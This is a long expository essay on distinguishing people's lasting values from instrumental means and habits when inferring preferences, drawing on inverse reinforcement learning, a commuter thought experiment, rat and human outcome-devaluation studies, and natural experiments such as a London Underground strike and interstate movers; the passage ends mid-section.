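# Telling Lasting Values from Habits and Means When Learning What People Want

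## Ends, means and habits, and why one setting cannot separate them

Preference inference is the attempt to learn what people want by watching what they do. Economists call it revealed preference analysis. According to Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004), they infer a decision process from the choices they observe and use it to predict behaviour in other settings. Computer scientists took up a version of the problem around 2000, partly to build machines that could learn a task from a demonstration.

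In any one setting, people do some things for their own sake, some because they happen to serve a goal there, and some out of habit. As long as the setting stays the same, an observer can ignore the difference, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour well enough. The difference matters when someone has to act on these people's behalf in a setting where the old means no longer work.

### Wanting, using and repeating

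A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental action is one a person chooses because, in the present setting, it leads to something else she wants. A habit is a response that familiar cues trigger, and it persists even when the person no longer wants its outcome.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates ends and means with a trip to buy chocolate. You put the car keys in your pocket because you need the car to reach the supermarket. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and you take the keys out again. You still want chocolate, so you order a chocolate pizza.

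His formal version attaches utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to actions, and treats the two as different types of quantity. If your sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and penicillin gives her a 0.9 chance of living against 0.3 without it, then giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9. If you came to believe that penicillin cut her chance to 0.1, you would withhold it, though you would want her to live just as much as before. Instrumental value depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so it can disappear as soon as those beliefs change.

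Habits lack this flexibility. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call behaviour goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the person wants that result at the moment of choice. Past rewards reinforce a habit, which then runs regardless of what its outcome is worth now. Habits form through long repetition, so an action typically starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual later. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024), a meta-analysis of habit research on alcoholism, places each response somewhere on a continuum between goal-directed and habitual.

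Philosophers have found it hard to draw the line between ends and means. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, calls valuing "final" when someone values a thing for its own sake and "non-final" when she values it for the sake of something else. Non-final valuing includes more than valuing tools. For example, a baker values a cup of sugar as part of a cake, and a miner values a canary as a sign that the air is safe.

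Several philosophers, though not all, hold that people can value a thing for its own sake even when their valuing it depends on something else. For example, people cherish an heirloom only because of whom it belonged to, but on this view they still cherish it for itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, therefore separate final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake, from intrinsic value, which depends only on the thing's internal properties. Whether someone would accept a replacement also doesn't settle whether they value a thing for its own sake. One pleasure may be as good as another just like it and still be worth having for its own sake, while a woman who loses her partner's family ring may care about it only for her partner's sake and still need to find that very ring.

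Tenen's own proposal distinguishes final from non-final valuing by the reason behind a response. To value a thing non-finally is to be disposed to want it to contribute to something else, as a cause or as a part, and to treat that desire as a reason to protect, acquire or use it. Someone who values a thing finally may protect, acquire and use it in the same ways, but not because they want it to contribute to something else. This is a problem for an observer, who sees the responses but has to guess the reasons.

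### Rewards, values and policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn to act to collect reward, has terms for these ideas. A state is a situation an agent can be in, such as being at home or on a bridge. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows each action in each state. Researchers often call the surroundings as a whole the "environment". A policy, the part of an agent that an observer can see, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

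A reward function gives a number for each state or action, showing how good it is in itself. A value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward:

value of a state = its own reward + expected value of the state that comes next

Means therefore have value, just as ends do. If eating the chocolate has reward 1, nothing else has any reward, and the plan is sure to work, then having the keys, sitting in the car and standing in the shop each have value 1 too. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against adding such values up. The total for the keys, the car, the shop and the chocolate would be 4, but the whole plan yields a reward of only 1.

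Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms for the task and identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that the same policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

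A policy is a list of choices that were good under particular dynamics, so an agent that copies it may do badly when the dynamics change. A value function has the same weakness because the old dynamics were used to compute it. A reward function leaves the dynamics out, so a learner can combine it with the new dynamics and work out again what to do. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say more cautiously that a reward can transfer "in principle", but that demonstrations under one set of dynamics only partly determine it.

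### The commuter, the bridge and the tunnel

A commuter crosses a bridge to her office every morning. There is also a tunnel, but it is a dead end. She could instead stay at home. Setting out takes a little effort, which reduces her reward by, say, 0.1.

Suppose she cares only about being at the office, so the office has reward 1. Taking the bridge is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, taking the tunnel is worth −0.1, and staying at home is worth 0. Now suppose she is indifferent to the office and loves the bridge, so the bridge has reward 1 instead. All three options are worth the same as before. Habit explains her mornings equally well, without any calculation. She once had some reason to go this way, and now stepping out of the front door is enough to start her on the route.

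The commuter's mistakes do not reveal what she values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a common model of noisy choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power α × (value of the option). A larger α means the agent picks the best option more reliably. With α = 5, she takes the bridge on about 98% of mornings whether she wants the office or loves the bridge, so she takes the tunnel by mistake equally often in both cases.

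Watching for another ten years would not help. More generally, Villin and colleagues state that no number of demonstrations in a setting can reveal a change in the reward that leaves the optimal policy there the same. Moving the reward from the office back to the only road that leads to it is such a change. It is a simple case of shaping, which alters the reward's numbers but not the best behaviour in the original setting.

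To learn more, the observer has to change something. Here are two ways to do that, assuming for now that the commuter knows about each change before she leaves home.

The first test swaps where the two routes lead, so that the tunnel goes to the office and the bridge is a dead end. The view from the bridge stays the same. If she wants to be at the office, she takes the tunnel. If she loves the bridge or walks there out of habit, she still goes onto the bridge.

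In the second test, the roads stay the same, but scaffolding on the bridge hides the view. The bridge is still the only way to work, so a commuter who wants to reach the office crosses anyway, and so does the habitual commuter. One who crossed to enjoy the bridge would now lose 0.1 and gain nothing, so she stays at home.

| | Wants to be at the office | Enjoys the bridge | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
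| Original setting | bridge | bridge | bridge |
| Test one: roads swapped | tunnel | bridge | bridge |
| Test two: bridge loses its charm | bridge | no bridge | bridge |

Swapping the roads lets an observer identify the wish to be at the office, but not tell enjoyment from habit. Spoiling the bridge lets the observer identify enjoyment, but not tell the wish for the office from habit. An observer who has seen both mornings can tell all three apart, because each column has a different pair of answers.

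Psychologists use the same two kinds of change to define goal-directed action. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) defines an action as goal-directed when it responds both to changes in its causal link to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. In outcome devaluation, the best-known laboratory procedure, experimenters make an outcome unwanted after training and check whether the action that earned it continues. For the commuter, the nearest equivalent would be a public holiday that left her no reason to be at the office. The office-minded commuter would stay home, while the other two would still cross the bridge. Like the road swap, this test by itself cannot distinguish a habit from an action that the agent enjoys.

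The table also assumes pure motives, but most people's are mixed. Suppose the commuter gets a reward of 0.3 from reaching the office and 0.7 from crossing the bridge. In the original setting, the bridge is still worth 0.9 to her. After the swap, it is worth 0.6 and the tunnel 0.2, so she takes the bridge. If instead the bridge stops being rewarding, it still gets her to the office, which is worth 0.2 after the effort, so she takes the bridge again. She has no habit, but she makes the same choices as someone acting from habit. Making both changes together distinguishes them, because she now takes the tunnel and only someone acting from habit still takes the bridge.

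An example from Tenen suggests another possible mistake. A cyclist may admire a bicycle for its own sake because of the sleek lines that make it fast. A commuter could likewise love the bridge for its own sake, as a fine piece of working engineering, and lose interest once it led nowhere. An observer who saw her abandon it after the swap would be wrong to conclude that she had valued it only as a means.

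### What the commuter believes

Now suppose she does not know about the changes. If she wants only to be at the office, she takes the bridge on the morning of the swap because she has not heard that it is a dead end, and she takes it in test two because it does lead to work. A bridge-lover who has heard about neither the swap nor the scaffolding also takes the bridge both times. Ignorance therefore produces the same pair of answers as habit, even in two people who want different things.

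Beliefs are therefore a fourth unknown, alongside ends, means and habits. Balleine and Dezfouli similarly caution that when an action fails laboratory tests for goal-directed control, the actor may just be confused or forgetful, or have trouble connecting what she believes with what she wants.

What an observer can learn about someone's preferences depends on what she assumes that person believes. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences and allows for false beliefs. In one of their examples, a figure takes a longer route than necessary and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. It may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut store on the direct route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The program does not settle on one explanation. If the figure strongly believed that the noodle shop was open, the route is best explained by a strong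 liking for noodles. If it did not believe that, the route carries no information about its taste for noodles.

Manski shows how far this can go with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Experimenters often see proposers offer half, and have read this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines proposers with one of two aims: to maximize their own expected payoff, or to maximize the expected product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness. He then gives them three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. For a pot of $12, his formulas yield these offers:

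| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from $0 to $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are entirely selfish. A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected makes the same offer as a fair one.

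Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because people working out the odds in their own lives face the same inference problems as economists, who often cannot agree on the answer. He proposes asking people in surveys what probabilities they assign to the events that matter to their choices. This relies on people reporting their beliefs faithfully, which he mostly takes for granted. We could ask the commuter, on the morning of the swap, how likely the bridge is to get her to work. If she answers "almost certain", her crossing is no evidence of habit. If she says it has no chance and sets off across it anyway, we can rule out ignorance, but either habit or a fondness for the bridge could still explain her choice.

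## Devalued rewards: rats, laboratory volunteers and stale popcorn

Psychologists first worked out how to tell aims from habits in rats, because an experimenter can control almost everything a rat has learned about a lever, even though she can't ask the rat what it expects from it. For much of the twentieth century, they disagreed about why a rat presses a lever for food. Nelson (2006) describes the two positions in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. According to the stimulus–response theory, each reward strengthens a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the rat need not know what pressing leads to. The rival theory is that the rat presses because it expects food and wants it. A hungry rat would press under either theory, so watching it press doesn't show which one is right.

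Around 1980 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, developed what became the standard test, outcome devaluation.

### How the test works

The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then she takes the lever away, lets the rat eat some pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. In another version, she instead lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more. Finally, she switches off the pellet dispenser, gives the lever back and counts the presses.

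The lever has to be out of reach during the second step because a rat that fell ill after pressing could learn to avoid the lever without knowing that it delivered pellets. When the two experiences are kept apart, they can affect pressing only if the rat connects the fact that pressing brings pellets with the fact that pellets are now disgusting. The dispenser stays off for the same reason. Nelson points out that if pressing delivers the sickening pellets, a drop in pressing could reflect foresight or just punishment weakening a habit.

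The test also needs a comparison group, since illness might put a rat off pressing in general. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats one food that they earned by pressing a lever and another that came free. They then used illness to turn one group against the earned food and the other against the free food. The group that disliked the earned food pressed less. A later test, with food available again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

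### How much training makes a habit

The early results conflicted. In 1980 Adams trained rats for five days, then made them averse to their sucrose pellets, and they pressed the lever as much as rats that still liked the pellets. The rats in the 1981 experiments, which had earned only 100 pellets each, did cut back. In 1982 Adams tested the effect of the amount of training directly. By Nelson's account, some of his rats earned 100 pellets, at one per press, and others earned 500. He then made half of the rats averse to the pellets and tested them all with the dispenser off. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, the averse ones pressed significantly less than the others. Among those that had earned 500, averse and non-averse rats pressed at comparable rates. When Adams switched the dispenser back on, the averse rats cut back regardless of training, which showed that the heavily trained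 ones had kept pressing even though they had learned to dislike the pellets.

Adams's follow-up experiments suggest that repetition alone does not explain when an action becomes a habit. In one, rats made about as many presses as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. Rats that spread the presses over two days still adjusted when the pellets lost their value, but rats that spread them over ten days did not. In another, rats ate hundreds of free pellets with the lever withdrawn and earned only about 100 by pressing. They also failed to adjust, although rats that earned 100 pellets without getting free ones did adjust. How the animal earns its food also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared ratio schedules, where faster pressing earns proportionally more, with interval schedules, where a press pays only after some time has passed. After initial training and two further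 sessions of 30 pellets each, the ratio rats adjusted to devaluation and the interval rats did not. Adams's puzzling 1980 results came from rats that had mostly worked on an interval schedule, which may partly explain their behavior.

An experiment that changed what a lever did, instead of what the food was worth, had a similar result. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers that both delivered pellets. They then added sugar solution that arrived at random times, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. This change is comparable to swapping the commuter's roads. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to hold back from pressing that lever, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

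Other laboratories trained rats for a long time and found no habit. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) taught rats two actions for the same reward, giving them moderate practice on one and extensive practice on the other. When that reward lost its value, the rats cut back on both equally. In a 1988 study, the more practised actions were, if anything, more sensitive to the loss of value. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days and found the two groups equally goal-directed on their overall measure. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still eased off after drinking their fill, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100, though individual rats varied. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting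 Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* tested 13 rats in trials that began when a lever slid into the box. These rats adjusted to the loss of value after one session but stopped doing so within a few more.

Dickinson and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to how many actions the rat can choose from. A well-trained rat with only one lever presses at a high, steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. If several actions and rewards are available, the rat keeps seeing what difference each action makes. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the number of repetitions is a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit.

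### Planning and caching

Reinforcement learning offers one explanation for how an animal could dislike a food and still work for it. A planner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and works out an action's value when it needs to choose. An agent that uses cached values stores a single number for each action and adjusts it a little each time it takes that action. The number contains no information about which outcome it came from.

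Take a rat whose pellets are each worth 1, and suppose it updates its cached value for pressing by this rule:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward just received − old value)

The cached value of pressing starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after the first pellet and 0.19 after the second, and reaches about 0.985 after 40. Then, away from the lever, the pellets make the rat ill, and a pellet's value drops to −1. A planner works out at once that pressing is now worth −1, because pressing brings a pellet. The cached value is still 0.985, because the rat hasn't pressed since. In a test with the dispenser off, each press brings nothing and takes a tenth off the cached value, which is still about 0.47 after seven presses. With the dispenser on, each press brings a pellet worth −1, and the cached value is just below zero after seven presses. A rat that relied on its cache would therefore keep pressing for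 a while in the first test and soon stop in the second, as Adams's 500-pellet rats did.

This doesn't yet explain why more training should matter, since the cached value is nearly as high after 40 pellets as after 240. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposes that the rat plans or uses the cache depending on whether planning is worth the time. In the model, the cache holds a range of likely values for each action, which narrows with experience. The benefit of planning is the expected gain from learning an action's true value. The reward lost by planning is the time it takes multiplied by the rate at which the animal has been earning reward.

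In a made-up example, a rat early in training has experience that makes pressing equally likely to be worth 1.2 or 0, while grooming is worth 0.5. Pressing has the higher average, 0.6, so the rat would change its choice only if it learned that pressing was worth 0. It would then gain 0.5 by grooming instead, so the information is worth ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. If planning takes two seconds and the rat could otherwise earn 0.05 a second, it forgoes 0.1 by planning. That is less than 0.25, so it should plan. After much more training, the rat's experience puts the value of pressing between 0.9 and 1.1. Pressing is better than grooming anywhere in that range, so the information is worth nothing. Planning would still mean forgoing 0.1, so the rat should just press.

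Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with either 40 or 240 training trials, and changed the food's reward from +1 to −1 before the test. The model includes some random choice, and the simulated rat never chose the lever more than about 60% of the time. After 40 trials it was still planning, and its preference for the lever disappeared as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer version, planning time had fallen to zero after almost 100 trials. Devaluation at trial 240 had no immediate effect because it took place away from the lever and so did not widen the cached range. The rat then received no reward in the test, so its average reward fell. This meant it gave up less reward by taking time to plan, and it gradually went back to planning.

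The same model offers an explanation for some of the failures to produce habits. If two levers deliver different foods that the rat likes equally, the ranges of their cached values keep overlapping however long training lasts, so knowing the exact values stays useful. The simulated rat was still planning after 240 trials, and real rats in an experiment of this kind also stayed sensitive to devaluation. The model predicts a habit when one food is clearly better, but in 2011 Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

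### Habits that store no values

In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) reject the idea that a habit contains a cached value. In their model, an action becomes more habitual each time the agent takes it in a given situation, whatever the outcome. The arithmetic can look the same as for a cached value. If each press moves the strength of the habit a tenth of the way towards 1, forty presses bring it to about 0.985. But this number measures how regularly the rat has pressed, whether or not it received pellets, so an unrewarded press raises it even though the same press would lower a cached value.

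Which account is right affects what we can infer about people's preferences from their habits. A cached value summarises past rewards, so an old habit would be evidence that the action once led to something the person liked. A value-free habit would show only that she used to repeat the action often, perhaps because an employer insisted.

The evidence is mixed on whether habits consist of cached values or come from repetition. Researchers can use a computer game called the two-step task to estimate how much a person plans and how much she relies on cached values. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite two studies that compared these estimates with performance in a devaluation test. People who planned more adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but reliance on cached values made no difference. If habits consisted of cached values,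 we would expect people who relied on them more to do worse. But the behavior of Adams's rats that ate free pellets is hard to explain if habits come from repetition, because eating those pellets gave them no extra practice at the lever.

### Five attempts to give people habits

By 2018 only one published experiment had made healthy people less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 volunteers press keys for M&Ms or corn chips, some for one day and some for three, and then eat one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

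Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments. In the first two, volunteers pressed pedals to avoid a shock to the wrist or an unpleasant noise in the ear, and the experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece. The third used pictures of coins and an announcement of a stock market crash that made some coins costly to collect. The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure in New York and Amsterdam, without the brain scanner she had used.

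| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Collecting coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture, for the same people |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days (on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses) |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days (on average 2,105 or 11,407 presses) |

None of them worked. Volunteers in the shock experiment cut their responses by 74% on the side with the dead electrode and by 2% on the other, and the extra training did not significantly change this gap. In Amsterdam, the three-day group reduced its pressing for the unwanted snack by 1.65 presses a second, compared with 1.1 for the one-day group. This difference was not significant either, but if the extra training had formed a habit, the three-day group should have cut back less than the one-day group.

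A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too weak to find one. For the coin task and the two snack experiments, de Wit and colleagues calculated that the data were roughly four times as likely if longer training had no effect on sensitivity as if it had one. The shock and noise results barely favored either possibility. The groups were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's, so the experiments could have missed a weaker one.

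Three days may also be too short to form a habit. One diary study found that people took 66 days on average, with a range of 18 to 254. And people may form habits in the laboratory but override them, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026). They point to experiments in which volunteers gave the old, practised response when they had to respond very quickly, but the same people gave the right one when they had more time. On this view, a person can pass a devaluation test and still have a habit.

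Failing a devaluation test is ambiguous too. De Wit and colleagues note that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so a person who keeps responding may have a strong habit or be poor at planning. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder do badly on such tests, and many researchers took this as a sign of excessive habit. In one study of these patients, however, performance correlated with how well they knew which action produced which outcome, but not with how well they had learned which action belonged to which cue, which looks more like a weakness in planning.

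### When the reward has not really lost its value

Pool and colleagues later repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it with volunteers in a scanner. Both teams again found that three days of training produced no stronger habits than one day did. But when they sorted the volunteers by how they had responded, most people in both training groups had hardly adjusted to devaluation. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits so efficiently that one day is enough.

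Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think these people still wanted the snack. Someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms knows she won't have to eat the ones she earns in the test, and she may want them for later. She may also press because she thinks the experimenter wants a high score, or because the alternative is to sit and do nothing. She may even have stopped eating before she was full because someone was watching. The earlier experimenters had checked that people rated the snack as less pleasant after eating it, but only on average across the whole group. The average can fall sharply while some people like the snack as much as ever, and the test would then label those people habitual.

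To make sure that the outcome really was unwanted, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making volunteers lose money when they got it. They analysed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. As they had predicted, training length again had no effect. They had also predicted a single, goal-directed group. The analysis found two groups, but most volunteers were goal-directed, and apparent habits were much rarer than with snacks. The remaining habit-like responses were more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well and among those who had misunderstood the instructions. When they reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera, they again found more habit-like responses where devaluation had worked less well.

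I would not take this as proof that the earlier volunteers had no habits. Losing money gives people a reason to pay attention, and attention may keep a habit in check. Similarly, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) proposes that whether a habit shows depends on how much a person stands to gain by controlling it. In Eder and Dignath's experiments, people learned to link symbols with red or yellow lemonade and to press keys for each drink. Seeing a lemonade's symbol made people press more for it. After the experimenters spoiled one lemonade with a bad-tasting additive, its symbol lost this effect when people had to drink their winnings straight away. When they could take the winnings home in bottles, the effect vanished at first and then returned. On this account too, apparent habits should be rarest where devaluation is most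 effective, so the correlation that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found is not enough to decide between the two explanations. It does undermine the claim that a day of key pressing creates strong habits in most people, because that claim depends on each of them having stopped wanting the outcome.

### Stale popcorn

If laboratory training is too short, researchers can instead study habits that people already have. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave people in a cinema fresh or stale popcorn. Those who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale, but those with a strong popcorn habit ate as much stale popcorn as fresh.

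This differs from a test with the dispenser off, because people taste the outcome with every mouthful, so ignorance is not a good explanation for why they keep eating. To test whether habitual popcorn eaters are just less fussy, or more polite about free food, the experimenters moved the test to a meeting room. There, as de Wit and colleagues also report, a strong cinema habit no longer predicted how much stale popcorn people ate, although an unfussy or polite person should have eaten it in either place.

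The meeting-room comparison doesn't rule out that someone might enjoy popcorn, stale or not, as part of an evening at the cinema and see no point in it elsewhere. In a second experiment everyone stayed in the cinema, and the researchers had some people eat with their non-dominant hand. Those with strong habits now ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Someone who valued popcorn as part of the occasion could have eaten it with either hand. Using the wrong hand is awkward and would slow anyone down, but it would slow people eating fresh popcorn too.

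The two changes interrupt the habit at different points. The meeting room removes the cue, as a house move or a strike on the usual train line can, while switching hands leaves the cue in place but blocks the practised movement. Together they are stronger evidence of habit than the stale popcorn alone. The main weakness is that people reported their own habits. The researchers could randomly assign the room, the popcorn and the hand, but not years of filmgoing, and habitual popcorn eaters may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

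### What persistence says about a person's values

When an action survives devaluation, the most direct conclusion is that the outcome's current value was not controlling it during the test. Even this conclusion assumes that the actor had registered the change. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sugar solution. They made eight rats ill right after drinking, to put them off the sugar, and another eight six hours later, too late to have that effect. The next day, the rats that had been made ill right away did less of the second action, the one next to the reward, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill also cut back on the first action. Apparently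 they had to find out that they no longer liked the sugar before this could affect the earlier step. Rescorla found that rats could adjust without a second taste, possibly because his apparatus put fewer steps between the action and the food. Still, an experimenter who looked only at the first action could mistake an animal that had not yet discovered its dislike for one acting from habit.

If the actor does know, its preferences may show in something else it does. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) trained 23 mice to press one of two levers, depending on a tone, for two different drinks. Fifteen stopped training once they had learned the task, and eight continued for about twelve more days on average. After the experimenters made one drink repellent, the mice with extra training kept pressing the lever for it, but they checked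 the drinks port for it less often and licked less. An observer could have learned from their licking, but not from their lever pressing, that they no longer wanted that drink.

If someone's action persists in a sound devaluation test, a learner should treat it as weak evidence that she wants its usual outcome now. It isn't evidence that she usually dislikes the outcome, because the experimenter made it unwanted for the test. Someone who eats a lot of stale popcorn may be very fond of fresh popcorn. She may also value the action itself, as the bridge-loving commuter does.

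A habit can serve something a person cares about even when its immediate result doesn't matter to her. Eder and Dignath give the example of Tom, who has a beer every day after work. He may not be thirsty, and he may not drink it for the taste, but the beer is part of an evening of leisure that he does want. Spoiling the beer tests whether he drinks it for the taste, not whether he wants the evening of leisure. Similarly, a driver who fastens her seat belt to move the car two metres up the drive would fail a devaluation test, because she fastens it even when its usual benefit is gone. She may still care a great deal about surviving a crash, and may have made a habit of the belt so that she wouldn't have to think about it each time.

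## People whose surroundings change: movers and diverted commuters

Researchers who study routines that took years to form usually wait for something to disrupt those routines, such as a transfer to another university, a strike that closes a station, or a family's move to another state. In these natural experiments, which nobody arranged for research, some of a person's circumstances change and others stay the same. The drawback is that researchers have to work out what else changed and whether the people affected were unusual to begin with.

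### Students who changed universities

Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students who transferred to Texas A&M University in spring 2002. The students answered questions about exercising, watching TV and reading the newspaper about a month before the semester began, and again four weeks into it. The researchers scored each habit from 0 to 9 by multiplying how often a student had done the activity at the old university by how stable the circumstances had been. A student who exercised almost every day scored 9 if they did it in the same gym, and 3 if they rarely did it in the same place.

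If familiar surroundings trigger a habit, a student with a strong habit should keep it up regardless of what she now intends, as long as her surroundings stay much the same. If her surroundings change, she has to decide what to do, and her intentions should begin to matter. The table shows how much more often students did each activity, measured roughly in standard deviations, for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale.

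| Activity and what changed | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (circumstances in general) | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.51 |
| TV (location) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper (whether roommates read it) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

In the best three of twelve results, intentions made little difference to students who had a strong habit and whose surroundings had hardly changed, but they did matter for other students. There were twelve results because the researchers tried four measures of change on each activity. In four other results, one of them marginal, strong habits weakened when surroundings changed, but the influence of intentions did not increase by a statistically significant amount. The remaining five showed neither pattern.

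The transfer also changed what the students wanted. Their intentions to exercise before and after the move correlated at only 0.13, compared with about 0.5 for watching TV and reading newspapers. But intentions shifted about as much among students with weak habits as among those with strong ones, so the shift doesn't explain why the strong habits broke down. Students who wanted to drop a habit also didn't consistently seek out new surroundings. Newspaper-reading habits were disrupted both when other people stopped joining in and when they started, though we would expect only the first if students read for the company.

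The study relies on students' own reports, and another 47 students did not return for the second session. Even if its conclusion is right, it separates habits only from intentions, and an intention to exercise can be a means to fitness or to seeing friends. The intentions did not last very well either, so an observer who waited for the move to break a student's exercise habit and then recorded what she intended would have learned little about what she had intended two months earlier.

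### Commuters during a strike

In February 2014, London Underground workers went on strike for 48 hours, and 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least part of that time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to see what commuters did afterwards. They studied 18,113 people who had taken the Underground in the morning rush hour on all 18 ordinary working days in their data and on at least one strike day. Every station reopened after the strike, so anyone who preferred their old route could return to it.

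Some diverted commuters did not return to their usual journey after the strike. The probability of making that journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among commuters who had departed from it during the strike than among those who had not. Among 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, the share who had switched by the last day of the data was 5.4 percentage points higher in the diverted group.

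These figures may be too high, because people partly chose whether to change their usual journey. Someone already tired of her route may have been readier to try another. Counting people as diverted only if their usual station closed removes most of this problem and cuts the two differences to 0.9 and 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues consider the new figures too low, since the closure of a station where people change trains would also have diverted many commuters in the comparison group. They published a later version in 2017 with the same main conclusion. It covered nearly 100,000 commuters, according to *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column by Ormerod from that year.

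The switchers had evidently not been attached to their old route. Two days is too short to form a new habit, and many of them kept trying alternatives after the strike before settling on one. Most likely, they switched because they had learned something about the routes. The Underground map is a diagram that distorts distances, and commuters generally changed most in areas where it is most misleading. On average, diverted commuters also cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others did, or some 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. This average includes the large majority who returned to their old route.

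For these people, the old route was a means, and not a very good one. They might still have been right to stop looking, if looking was enough trouble. Larcom and colleagues calculate that trying the best untested route for one day would have had to cost a commuter more than £380 to justify never trying it. That assumes she had a fair idea of how much time she might save, which someone who trusts the map may not have. In the terms of the bridge and the tunnel, the strike changed a belief. An observer who saw her take the same route ten mornings in a row and concluded that she liked it would have been wrong, because she took it only for lack of knowing a better one.

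### Shoppers who moved to another state

A move between American states changes far more than a strike does, and its effects last for decades. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) studied 38,098 households that scanned the barcodes of their groceries for two years, and asked them where they had lived before. In each of 238 product categories, they measured how often a household bought the leading brand rather than the runner-up. This frequency varies a good deal from state to state.

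Lifelong residents can't tell us why. They see the prices, shelves and advertisements of their own state, and they have also been buying its brands all their lives. Someone who has just moved faces the new state's shops with the old state's experiences behind her. If her purchases change straight away, the cause must be the shops, because her past is the same as it was the week before. Whatever doesn't change straight away comes from her past. The researchers put each mover on a scale:

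relative share = (mover's share − birth state's share) / (current state's share − birth state's share)

Each state's share is the average for people who have always lived in that state. A mover scores 0 if she still shops like the people she grew up with and 1 if she shops like her new neighbours.

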